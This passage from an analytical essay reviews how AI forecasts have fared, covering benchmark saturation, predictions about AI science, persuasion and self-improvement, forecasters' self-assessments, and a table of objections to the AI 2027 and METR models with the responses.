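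The essay did not name FrontierMath's hardest tier, but QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September Epoch AI declared it saturated too, after Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version.

However, saturated benchmarks can't settle the dispute. Both sides thought saturation was possible, which is a weak prediction because it is compatible with either result. Narayanan and Kapoor had also said in advance that saturation would prove little about jobs.

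The prediction that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029 also now looks doubtful. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many of them with proofs that a computer can check. People may reasonably disagree about whether mathematics counts as science here and how independently the model worked, and OpenAI says that results without formal proofs could contain errors. But early 2029 is still more than two years away.

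It is too early to check the claim that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. Even if AI can do this by then, the AI 2027 authors won't have been wrong, because they said only that failure would not surprise them much. The two sides said they were working on measures that would distinguish their views sooner.

### Have the critics graded themselves?

So far, forecasters have scored their own predictions more than their critics have scored theirs. Ajeya Cotra has done so for two years running. In an earlier post, she found that her predictions for 2025 were somewhat too high for benchmark scores and far too low for revenue. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she revisited her prediction that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She had thought the prediction was clearly wrong, but found the evidence more ambiguous when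 she looked closely.

Predicting benchmark scores accurately doesn't necessarily make a forecaster's AGI date credible. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that two people can expect the same scores and still disagree about AGI because one thinks benchmarks mean less. Its author did not think forecasters as a group should change their views much after overestimating benchmark progress in 2025.

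In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor repeat their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They give no date by which to judge either claim. In June 2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, reported that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This is some evidence against the second claim, but giving to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests.

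Lunt predicted, among other things, that at the end of 2027 AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself and that nothing particularly scary would have happened. METR's findings at Anthropic already make the first prediction look doubtful, though much depends on what counts as "meaningfully". titotal gave no alternative date that could be checked, which is reasonable for someone who argues only that a model is unsound.

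The forecasting groups have generally changed their inputs more than the structure of their forecasts. They have revised doubling times, thresholds and estimates of uplift, sometimes by large amounts. The AI Futures Project has replaced its model and added new ways to estimate when coding will be automated, but it still expects capability to rise steadily with effective compute until AI takes over AI research. The table compares the main objections with the responses.

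| Objection | Response | Main cause | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath contained errors | Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 | Its own review | A program still grades final answers |
| Epoch AI did not properly disclose OpenAI's role | It admitted poor communication and promised to do better | Criticism | OpenAI's exclusive access to part of the benchmark |
| People read too much into time horizons | METR published a list of their limits | Criticism and misreadings | The fitted equation and the chart |
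| The AI 2027 timelines model had bugs and a poorly supported curve | The AI Futures Project fixed the bugs, then replaced the model | Criticism and its own research | Time horizons can still become infinite |
| Nobody knows what time horizon full automation requires | The AI Futures Project added uplift and revenue methods | Its own doubts and wider disagreement | All three methods rely on the authors' judgement |
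| A single compute figure can't determine capability | The AI Futures Project now displays the ECI | Its own doubts | The ECI still rises in line with the logarithm of effective compute |
| Benchmark scores don't show usefulness at work | The AI 2027 authors acknowledged an important gap | Discussion with critics | They still treat some benchmarks as important evidence |
| Economic change will be gradual | The AI 2027 authors agreed, up to strong AGI | Discussion with critics | They expect very rapid change afterwards |
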